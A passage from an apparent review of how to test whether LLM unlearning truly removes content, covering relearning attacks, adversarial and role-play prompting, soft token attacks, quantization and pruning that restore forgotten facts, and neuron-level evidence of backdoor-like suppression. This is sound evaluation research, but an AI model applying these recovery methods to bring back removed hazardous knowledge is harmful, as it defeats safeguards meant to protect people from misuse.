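On Random Birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was also high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. The original model scores near 100%, so a recovery rate under 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers therefore seem to have removed most of the birthdays, although they had removed little of the pretrained knowledge.

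Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so they warn about benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts. They had only one such data set, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found supporting evidence in models that process both images and text. It compares real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones that they learned by fine-tuning. Knowledge of the invented ones collapsed much faster during unlearning. Resisting relearning on TOFU, whose facts are also learned by fine-tuning, is therefore an easier test than resisting it on pretrained knowledge.

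In an older account of these results, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger wrote that no technique came close to halving the held-out accuracy on any of the data sets. The revised paper makes a narrower claim, limiting near-complete recovery to pretrained facts, and an assessor should use that version.

### A worked example

These invented figures show how the choice of formula changes the result. An assessor runs Deeb and Roger's test on four-option questions and gets the following accuracies on V:

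| Model | Accuracy on V |
|---|---|
| Original model, before and after training on T | 70% |
| Unlearned model | 30% |
| Unlearned model after training on T | 65% |
| Reference model after training on T | 27% |

Unlearning cost the model 40 points, and training on T brought back 35 of them. The share of lost accuracy regained is

$$\frac{65 - 30}{70 - 30} = 87.5\%$$

The raw ratio, which is Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, is

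$$\frac{65}{70} \approx 93\%$$

Both figures are correct, and here they lead to the same verdict. In other cases they don't:

| Case | Original | Unlearned | After training on T | Share regained | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 30% | 65% | 87.5% | 93% |
| Unlearning had little effect | 70% | 60% | 65% | 50% | 93% |
| Nothing came back | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 43% |

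"93%" alone could describe either of the first two models, and "43% recovery" could describe a model that recovered nothing. If one paper reports 88% and another reports 93%, a reader can't tell which unlearning method better resisted recovery without knowing how each paper calculated its figure.

The reference model's 27% shows that training on T taught almost nothing about V, since guessing alone gives 25%. If the reference model had scored 60%, the unlearned model's 65% would be weak evidence of hidden content, because T would have been giving the answers away. An assessor can also put the reference score into the formula in place of the unlearned model's score:

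$$\frac{65 - 27}{70 - 27} \approx 88\%$$

This version is better when unlearning pushes a model below chance, as HGU did on school subjects. Suppose a model falls from 70% to 15%, then rises to 25% after training on T. The first formula gives 18% regained, although the model is only guessing. Using the reference score as the floor gives a result slightly below zero.

Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. Deeb and Roger had 157 questions in V and ran each test twice, so their results are uncertain by about 5 points. With that uncertainty in the example's 65%, the share regained could be anywhere between 75% and 100%.

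Some papers report only the difference in accuracy before and after relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that this gap is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies. If one method goes from 40% to 60% and another from 25% to 50%, the second has the larger gap but ends with less usable knowledge. The paper therefore takes model versions with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning and compares their accuracy on V after the attack. Publishing all the accuracies is safest, because readers can then calculate any of these figures.

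### Recovery from loosely related text

Deeb and Roger assume an attacker who has part of the forget set, but someone who downloads a model may have none of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training on ordinary text about a related subject would be enough to recover the removed content.

Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on part of a forget set would bring back the rest. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of them. Next, they fine-tuned it on text that named only one book by each of the ten and asked for their other books. Depending on the amount of training, the model named 10% to 40% of the missing titles. After lighter unlearning, the success rate was above 70%. A control copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about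 the authors named none after training on the same text. More fine-tuning didn't always help, since a model trained for too long began to copy phrases from its new training text.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn memorized passages from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general facts about the main characters that quoted none of the text. They scored the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent lowered the overlap from 0.84 to 0.19, and training on the general facts raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the overlap fell to 0.03 and rose back to 0.72. The control again showed no effect, as the pretrained model's overlap was about 0.14 with or without training on the general facts. The test used only 15 passages, and the model had learned them by fine-tuning.

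For hazardous knowledge, they used the WMDP material and publicly available background text, with direct answers to the test questions filtered out. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.06 to 2.19 after unlearning with five different methods, and 4.97 to 6.2 after further training.

Unlike the others, this experiment had no control model that had never learned the hazardous material, because Zephyr already knew it. Three of the five retrained models scored higher than the original, so the training may have done more than undo the unlearning, such as making the models more willing to answer in full. Giving the original model the same extra training would have shown how much of the score came from such effects.

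The results also depended on how Hu and colleagues measured success. For RMU, they found the following:

| Zephyr-7B with RMU | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After further training | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.8% | 30.9% | 48.1% | 83% |
| Graded written answers (1 to 10) | 5.92 | 1.89 | 2.24 | 9% |

The retrained model often picked the right option in multiple-choice questions, but its written answers mostly repeated the same token. The low written score didn't show that the knowledge was gone, because adapting the attack to the layer that RMU had altered raised that score to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy fell to 40.3%.

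*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split within multiple-choice tests. An evaluator can score a model by the probability it gives to each option's letter or to its full text. After relearning, the unlearned models tended to match the original when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, especially after NPO. An assessor concerned about misuse also needs to test written answers, since someone seeking dangerous information needs an explanation.

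To study why training on related text can restore unlearned content, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B memorize lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model completed it every time after the longest training. With three appearances, it did so 23% of the time, and with one, never. They argue that unlearning makes each word less likely but leaves the association between the words in place, so making the first word likely again brings back the second.

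### Same subject or same sentence structure

If related text brings content back, a provider could protect a model by refusing customers' fine-tuning data on the forgotten subject. This works only if recovery depends on the subject of the training text. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark from much of the same team, supports the idea that it does. It sorts training texts by how closely they relate to the forgotten content. All of them brought some content back, but closely related text brought back more than general text, and meaningless filler (*Lorem ipsum*) brought back only a little.

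Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They point out that BLUR's texts differ in length and that each model trained for one full pass, so models given a longer text received more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a score taken at the end can miss the peak. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, training on *Lorem ipsum* led to about as much recovery as training on text about Harry Potter.

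They then compared subject and sentence structure directly, using TOFU. A Llama-2-7B model unlearned ten authors, and the test asked for the authors' full names from details such as birthplace and date of birth. One training text contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions of the same form, "What is the full name of the author born in…", about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they count the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

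$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

The bars stand for the length of a sentence, and identical sentences score 1. The questions with the same form had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. Training on them also brought back the names more often with all three unlearning methods. For instance, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions of the same form brought back the forgotten authors' names within a few steps, while training on other facts about those authors never did.

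Yoon and colleagues explain this by measuring how improbable unlearning made each part of the forgotten answers. Every answer begins with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author is…", followed by a name, and unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the names. Training on any text with the same phrasing makes the phrase likely again, and the model then produces the names too. This resembles Hu and colleagues' result with "Anthony" and "Mark".

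The effect may be weaker outside TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform. In BLUR's own data, the similarity scores of related and unrelated texts range only from 0.18 to 0.22, so differences in structure can't explain much there. One result from Hu and colleagues also fits the older view better. After they had lowered a model's WMDP accuracy to 24.7%, training on gibberish left it at 25.1%, while German background text, which shares little wording with the English questions, raised it to 43.8%, and English background text raised it to 47.8%. Subject matter therefore seems to contribute in some settings, though sentence structure alone can be enough.

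Both findings matter to a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models. A filter that blocks uploads about the forgotten topic would still let through a harmless set of questions that happens to use the same phrasing, so a customer could bring content back by accident. Assessors should use training text that resembles the test questions. Deeb and Roger do this by putting T and V in the same format, and Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when they match the format used in unlearning.

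### Giving other models the same training

Whatever text the assessor chooses, the result means little unless other models have had the same training. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about the authors in the dataset. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions about authors it had not seen in training, evidently because patterns in the questions gave away some of the answers. A tester who used these questions on an unlearned model, without training other models for comparison, would have counted this gain as recovery.

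Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators declare an *injection budget*, a limit on how much new information a test may put into the model. Recovery under a small budget can be very strong evidence that the model still held the knowledge. They cite a test by Łucki and colleagues, who trained an RMU model on only five examples from the retain set. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand test questions, yet the model's biosecurity accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%. Its accuracy before unlearning was 64.4%, so it regained 94% of what it had lost.

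Training on an unrelated subject further reduces the risk that the test itself teaches the removed content. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method, on school mathematics problems. The unmodified model received the same training as a control. Before this training, the unmodified model scored 73.2% on WMDP biosecurity. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy, while its general knowledge score fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%. Mathematics problems don't teach virology, and the model hadn't improved overall, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

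The version unlearned by gradient difference was harder to judge. Its biosecurity score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general knowledge score rose about as much, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had left the model close to guessing on both tests, and the extra training repaired it. Some of the biosecurity answers may have come back only because the model could again reason from ordinary biology.

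Damage to a model can also hide content. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 points of accuracy, averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some badly damaged versions regained little because their general behavior had already collapsed. Versions that had barely changed also regained little, because they had lost almost nothing. A small gain after training can therefore mean that the content is gone, that the model is damaged, or that the content was never removed. The model's accuracy before the attack and its general knowledge score help distinguish these cases.

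Reference models have limits too, because retraining one changes its results. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models with up to 1.7 billion weights. For each model, they built a reference by repeating the same training without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt the reference, its scores on individual facts shifted by at most 0.93 nats (natural-log units) in nine cases out of ten, which changes a fact's probability by a factor of up to about 2.5. In the noisiest model family, the shift was 2.9 nats, a factor of about 18. A difference smaller than these shifts between an unlearned model and a single reference model may be chance.

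Yang and Yeung also tried a fixed pass mark. They trained each unlearned model on the forgotten facts again and measured how far its predictions on other text were from those of the model before unlearning. A model that had forgotten cleanly should return to nearly the same predictions, so they set a limit of 0.5 nats. The reference model, which had never learned the facts, met the limit in only 7 of 45 cases. Any further training changes a model's predictions on other text, and longer training changes them more. An assessor should therefore base the pass mark on the scores of reference models after the same training, using several if possible. Roland and colleagues did something similar when they compared GRAM's recovery with that of models trained on filtered data.

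### What a passed test leaves open

Deeb and Roger say that their test can show that information remains but can't guarantee that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might uncover T and leave V hidden. To see how well the test works against more selective hiding, they built a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training the model to keep other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

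They rightly count this as a success for the test, but the share regained was only 76%, even though the first half of the network still held everything it had learned. A real unlearning method could therefore produce a similar figure without removing anything.

Some unlearning methods are also designed to make a model resist fine-tuning. Roger's essay describes how such resistance could defeat the test. Suppose that a developer trained a model to reveal hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and that no fine-tuning could break this behavior. The facts would clearly be in the weights, but the test would not detect them. Roger doubts that anyone can make a model this resistant against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and the test depends on his being right. Resistance to fine-tuning also means that testers have to try a wide range of training settings. For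 one method designed to produce it, Deeb and Roger recovered the facts only after trying many more settings than usual.

A reader of Roger's essay raised the opposite worry, that the test is too strict. Even if someone could remove every trace of Harry Potter from a model, the removal might leave a gap that lets the model reconstruct the rest from a little new text about Harry Potter. Roger replied that this would still be a problem, since an attacker could use the gap in the same way. His answer is persuasive for connected content, such as the plot of a novel. The worry hardly arises for unrelated facts, because a gap that lets a model recover the release year of *Pac-Man* has to contain that year in some form.

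The test's main limitation is that it needs unrelated facts. Deeb and Roger could remove skill-based questions from WMDP, but an assessor may care most about skills, and a skill such as writing code is hard to divide into parts that share no information. A model that relearns half of the skill will also relearn much of the other half.

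## Testing removal by questions, compression and inspection of the model's internals

A relearning test requires permission to train the model and a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another. An assessor who lacks either can still look for hidden content without training. Anyone who can send the model questions can ask about the content in different ways, and anyone who has the weights can also compress the model or examine its activations. These tests need fewer resources than relearning, and some give clearer evidence when they find something, but a model can pass all of them and still retain the content.

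### Asking in other ways

TOFU's scores come from the benchmark's own plainly worded questions and answers. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and Shukla (2024) changed the format of the questions to test whether unlearned models would then recall the answers. They concluded that measuring unlearning reliably requires several formats.

More recent tests use a second language model to search for wording that recovers removed content. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion weights, after fine-tuning it on all of TOFU's invented authors and applying six unlearning methods. Four of the methods, NPO, its variants SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU, change the model's weights. The other two change only the input, with SPUL adding trained vectors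 and ICUL adding worked examples with wrong answers. The standard scores came from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework with 13 unlearning algorithms and 16 evaluations.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to extract the forgotten answers from the four models with changed weights, using text alone. They used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors, and asked each question in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, rewording, and unfinished text for the model to complete. When an attempt failed, the second model rewrote the question and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

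| Method | Forget quality, 1% of authors | 5% | 10% | Adversarial questions that leaked (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | | | | 87.5% |

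NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored close to 1, the highest possible forget quality, yet their models leaked nearly as often as the model that had unlearned nothing. TOFU's test is weak on small forget sets, but that does not explain the mismatch, because all three methods also scored above 0.92 on the larger ones. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), which announced the study in November, describes the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

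Forget quality also depends heavily on the model and the tuning. Wang and colleagues' NPO baseline scored 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 5% forget set with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.965 for NPO here.

The leak rates need to be compared with those of a reference model never trained on the invented authors, and the study doesn't include one. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a SimNPO model that correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on him might well guess that from his name. The scoring model also counts some wrong answers as leaks. In TOFU, Al-Kuwaiti's father is a florist and his mother a game developer. An unlearned model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the scoring model rated that answer 0.739. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the automatic verdict was right on seven,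 with two false alarms and one missed leak. The reference model would therefore also have a leak rate above zero, and without that figure it is unclear how much of the 72.8% is recovery.

Some individual answers are much stronger evidence. For example, the NPO model repeated verbatim a 27-word sentence from TOFU about how an author's father's artistic skills and mother's training in sociology had shaped his writing. No model could produce that by guessing, so the content was still in the weights.

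The comparison between plain and adversarial questions is harder to interpret than it looks because the plain questions were scored by forget quality and the adversarial ones by the leak score. One of the eight adversarial styles did little more than add a request for a full factual answer to the plain question, and it produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Much of the gap may therefore come from forget quality, which doesn't check what the model writes in response to a question.

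The style of question still mattered. The models leaked least on multiple-choice questions, at 45% to 70%, and most in response to claims of authority or special permission, at 82.5% to 90%. The RMU model leaked in 95% of the text-completion trials. Questions that made one model leak often failed on another, and the correlation between each pair of methods was between −0.02 and 0.29. A fixed list of questions that broke one method is therefore a poor test of another.

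Translating the questions recovered much less. Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions into seven languages without adversarial wording, and 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They measured these leaks by word overlap, not with the scoring model, so if they compared replies with the English answers, a correct reply in Hindi would have counted as no leak. The leak rate in each language was nearly identical for all four methods, which suggests that it depends more on the language than on the unlearning.

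A model still holds the content if it gives a correct answer that nobody could guess and that the question didn't supply. Failure to give such an answer shows only that the questions tried did not recover the content. Gupta and colleagues say they did not test long conversations, automated search over the wording or indirect questions about related facts.

### When the test supplies the answer, and when silence gives it away

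A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. A tester with access to the weights can run a *soft token attack*, which adjusts these input vectors directly until the model produces a chosen answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such attacks can draw any information out of a model, whichever unlearning method its developers used. Because the tester chooses the answer in advance, the adjusted vectors can supply it, so a model that fails this test may not contain the removed content. Feng and colleagues proposed limiting the information that a test adds to a model, and that limit should cover inputs as well as training data.

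Questions can also reveal what a developer tried to remove, without recovering any of the answers. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes a search called TAS that uses only text access to the model and some of the retained data. TAS first identifies the unlearned subject, then inserts its name into question templates and ranks the resulting questions by how strongly the model refuses them. It identified the subject every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, with up to 99.7% fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Standard scores on the forget set did not predict which models would reveal this information.

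A reference model would treat a forgotten person like anyone else it never learned about, so a model that fails this test differs from one that never learned the content. For a privacy request, this difference is itself a leak because it can reveal who asked for deletion.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values, so it can erase a small edit to the weights.

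Suppose that the allowed values are 0.1 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4, so the compressed model has the weight it would have had without any unlearning. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.44 to 0.46, the edit survives, because 0.46 rounds to 0.5. For an edit of size $\delta$ that is smaller than the gap $s$ between allowed values, and for weights spread evenly across the gaps,

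$$\text{share of edits that survive} = \frac{|\delta|}{s}$$

In this example, an edit of 0.02 survives in one weight out of five. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256, so 8-bit rounding has much smaller gaps between values and erases fewer edits.

Unlearning methods usually make small edits to a model's weights because they have to preserve its other abilities. Rounding the weights can undo these edits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that rounding Llama-2-7B's weights to 4 bits brought back much of the content it had unlearned.

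In 2026, a researcher ran a small replication on TOFU with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that also covered *pruning*. Pruning is another kind of compression, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The score is the average probability the model gives to the correct answers about forgotten authors. It was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 in a reference model trained without those authors.

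| Method | After unlearning | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% of weights pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Before compression, the models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU and SimNPO all scored below the reference model, so all three methods appeared to have succeeded. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. With the reference score as the floor, rounding to 4 bits brought back 64% of the lost probability for gradient difference, 61% for RMU and 12% for SimNPO. Pruning 30% of the weights brought back about 94% for every method.

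The replication also compared the weights before and after unlearning. SimNPO had made larger changes than the other two methods, which fits its better resistance to rounding. The changes fell mostly on weights that were already close to zero. In one group of matrices, 76% of the weights that the gradient difference method changed most were among the smallest tenth by magnitude. Pruning deletes those small weights, and the edits with them, but keeps the larger weights that contribute most to the model's output.

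Compression can raise an unlearned model's general performance while restoring the content it was meant to forget. Gradient difference had lowered the model's general performance score to 0.465, compared with 0.648 for the reference model. Pruning 20% of the weights raised the score to 0.637 but also restored nearly all of the forgotten content, so a developer who checked only general performance would have seen an improvement.

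The exact figures deserve some caution because this is one small project, and its write-up lists 450 authors in TOFU, which Maini and colleagues built with 200. The recoveries are too large for such errors to explain easily, and they agree with the 2024 result.

If removed content returns after a model is compressed, that is unusually clear evidence that the removal was incomplete. Rounding a weight or setting it to zero can't teach a model the name of an invented author's first novel, so the information must already have been in the weights. Relearning tests need elaborate controls to support the same conclusion.

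Passing a compression test is much weaker evidence than failing one. SimNPO came fairly close to passing the 4-bit test but failed at 30% pruning, so resistance to one kind of compression doesn't guarantee resistance to another. A method can also pass by making larger edits to the weights, whether or not they remove anything. Abitante and colleagues' merged adapters kept the Harry Potter novels hidden after 4-bit rounding, but nobody tested whether the content was still there. The test adds nothing when a separate component masks the content, since the backbone still holds it at any precision.

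Developers should still run the test on every compressed version they release, because users often compress models themselves. Someone who shrinks an unlearned model to fit on a laptop could restore the removed content without meaning to.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

Questions and compression are both tests of a model's output. An assessor who has the weights can also check whether the model still computes the right answer internally. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic Fellows Program, November 2026) reports this check on publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity.

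Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The standard test checks which option's letter the model chooses. According to the news site Infobae, accuracy on this test fell toward chance, while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

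In Feng and colleagues' relearning tests, by contrast, models looked more fully recovered when scored by letter than by text. Assessors should therefore use both scoring methods, since either can miss content that the other finds.

The 14 models probably still hold much of the knowledge, but this count alone doesn't prove it. Guessing would put the right answer first 25% of the time across all the questions. A model that never learned cybersecurity would probably do better than that on the questions the original model got right, because the wording of some of them likely gives the answer away. Testing such a model as a reference would show how much better. The count also doesn't show that the other nine models lost the knowledge, since an unlearning method could hide an answer from this measurement too.

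### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how the unlearned models had come to fail. A neuron in a feed-forward network has an activation $a$, which depends on the text, and a fixed vector $d$. At each token it adds the product to the running total $h$ that later layers use:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,d$$

The methods that did best on the standard test worked like a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior when it appears in the input. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text but still responded weakly to other text. A neuron that used to add $0.1\,d$ would now add between $2\,d$ and $10\,d$, enough to overwhelm the signals that carry the answer. The knowledge remains, but the model can't use it while the trigger is present. GUARD-IT's gate does something similar from outside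 the model, but here fine-tuning has built the gate into the weights, where a file listing wouldn't show it.

With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to withstand later fine-tuning), the model instead appeared to compute the right answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, adds that these methods strengthened neurons that are active on all kinds of text by 3 to 50 times, or by hundreds of times for TAR. That explains why they damage unrelated abilities more.

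In several of the unlearned models, Shone and Dunlap then returned a few dozen neurons, out of about 460,000, to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers moved back to first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the result depended on the particular neurons that unlearning had changed.

The restored neurons had more plausibly been blocking answers computed elsewhere than storing the knowledge themselves. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts tested in the companion study on neurons, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase a single fact. A few dozen neurons could therefore hardly hold the answers to many different questions.

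Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a consistent direction. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, canceling this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The restoration check is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic attack, because it requires the original model's weights, and anyone who has those already has the knowledge. It helps an assessor tell whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only blocked access to it at a few neurons. If restoring a few selected neurons brings the answers back, and restoring random ones doesn't, the rest of the network still held the knowledge. If restoring the selected neurons doesn't bring the answers back, the content may be gone, or the method may have interfered with more neurons than the check restored.

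The companion study also shows what successful removal might look like. When the researchers disabled the neurons that a model used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. A model that lacks a fact tends to produce a plausible substitute, but most of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the true answer first.

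Neurons also serve several subjects, which makes it difficult to remove one subject without affecting others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron pushes the model toward the word "John" both in questions about a password-testing tool called John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove security knowledge would also affect the Gospel answer.

Shone and Dunlap did not study Anthropic's commercial models or test whether the recovered knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia also notes that their results don't show that full removal is impossible. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set didn't list, and they suggest separating dangerous knowledge during training, as GRAM does.

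### Networks small enough to read

Researchers have to infer what a large model's weights hold. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using two-layer networks, whose knowledge they could read directly. The networks learned logical rules such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". After training, particular neurons have large weights for exactly the inputs in one rule, so a researcher can see whether that rule is still there.

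They used three methods to make the networks forget one rule, tuned so that the networks no longer detected that rule but still detected the others. The first was gradient ascent. The second, called a *task vector*, fine-tunes a network to strengthen the unwanted knowledge, then moves the original weights the same distance in the opposite direction. The third distilled each network into a new one, using data that left out the rule.

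They then measured the angle between the old and new weights for the forgotten rule, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. As a check, they fine-tuned each network only on examples of the other rules, for up to 60 passes. They counted the forgotten rule as recovered when the network again detected 80% of its cases.

| Method | Distance from the original weights | Runs that recovered the rule | Median passes when it recovered |
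|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 37 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 14 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | |

Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the networks from detecting the rule but left its weights almost unchanged. Training on unrelated rules could then bring the rule back. Distillation produced different weights, and training on unrelated rules never brought the rule back.

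To see how recovery happened, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight changes made by unlearning, $d_0$, with those made by the later fine-tuning, $d_f$. They calculated how much of $d_f$ lay along the line of $d_0$:

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

A value of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the weights entirely along that line. For a rule with four inputs, movement in a random direction would average about 0.42, but the measured averages were all above 0.9. Fine-tuning on other rules therefore moved the weights back along nearly the same line as the edit. This may help explain why Łucki and colleagues could largely undo RMU with a handful of unrelated examples, although a two-layer network is much simpler than a language model.

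A small distance on this measure is strong evidence that an edit left the content in place. But the distance doesn't rank methods by how easily the content returns, since the content returned less often after gradient ascent than after task vectors, even though gradient ascent had the smaller distance. A large distance would not prove removal either, because two networks can hold the same rule in different neurons.

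### Measuring how far the representations moved

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) test large models by comparing activations instead of single weights. They pass the same text through the original and unlearned models and record the activations at each layer. One measure is the angle between the main directions in which the two sets of activations vary. Another is how far the center of the activations moved. They also estimate how sensitive each model's loss is to changes in its weights.

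Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the activations as a whole. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row for each input and every column shifted to average zero, the usual linear form is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that inputs that were close together in the original model remain so in the unlearned one. Rearranging the neurons changes a neuron-by-neuron comparison of weights but doesn't change CKA.

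Xu and colleagues use these measures with relearning tests to classify unlearning results in two ways. Forgetting is *catastrophic* if performance on retained material also collapses, and *reversible* if brief further training restores the forgotten performance. They made Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn material such as scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems, through a single request or up to 100 successive requests.

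A single unlearning request usually produced reversible forgetting with modest damage. Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before unlearning, and one pass of training on that set after unlearning brought it back to about 77% for two of the six methods. Since this training included the forgotten text, the scores alone can't distinguish recovery from new learning. Xu and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations had stayed largely intact, which supports recovery. With many requests and stronger settings, some models permanently lost both forgotten and retained abilities. Permanent forgetting confined to the target was very hard to achieve, and the study found one case that seemed to qualify.

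Small changes near the output can lower every standard score while the earlier layers work as before, which resembles the late suppression that Shone and Dunlap found. A CKA near 1 after a steep fall in accuracy suggests suppression, but this isn't conclusive, because a model that had truly lost a few facts would also keep most of its activations. Comparing the unlearned model with a reference model, where one exists, would show how much similarity to expect. A low CKA shows that the model changed a great deal, but the change could be damage to all its knowledge.

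The same study tested whether methods that need less compute could replace relearning. When unlearning had severely damaged a model's general performance but the loss was still reversible, adversarial questions, 4-bit rounding and examples placed in the prompt all failed to restore the content. Relearning restored it, fastest with the forget set and more slowly with unrelated text. An assessor who ran only those three tests on such a model would have wrongly concluded that the content was gone.

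The weight comparisons, CKA and neuron restoration all require both the original model and the unlearned one. Most research models start from public weights, so outsiders can run these checks. For a commercial model, only the developer has both versions, so an outside assessor would need the developer either to share the original or to run the comparison and publish the result.

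## Methods built to resist recovery, and how far they hold

Relearning, compression and inspection tests mostly show that in-place edits leave the content in the weights. Since 2025, researchers have designed methods with these tests in mind. Some edit a trained model more carefully, while others rebuild its weights or keep the content out of pretraining.

### Why the right outputs are not enough

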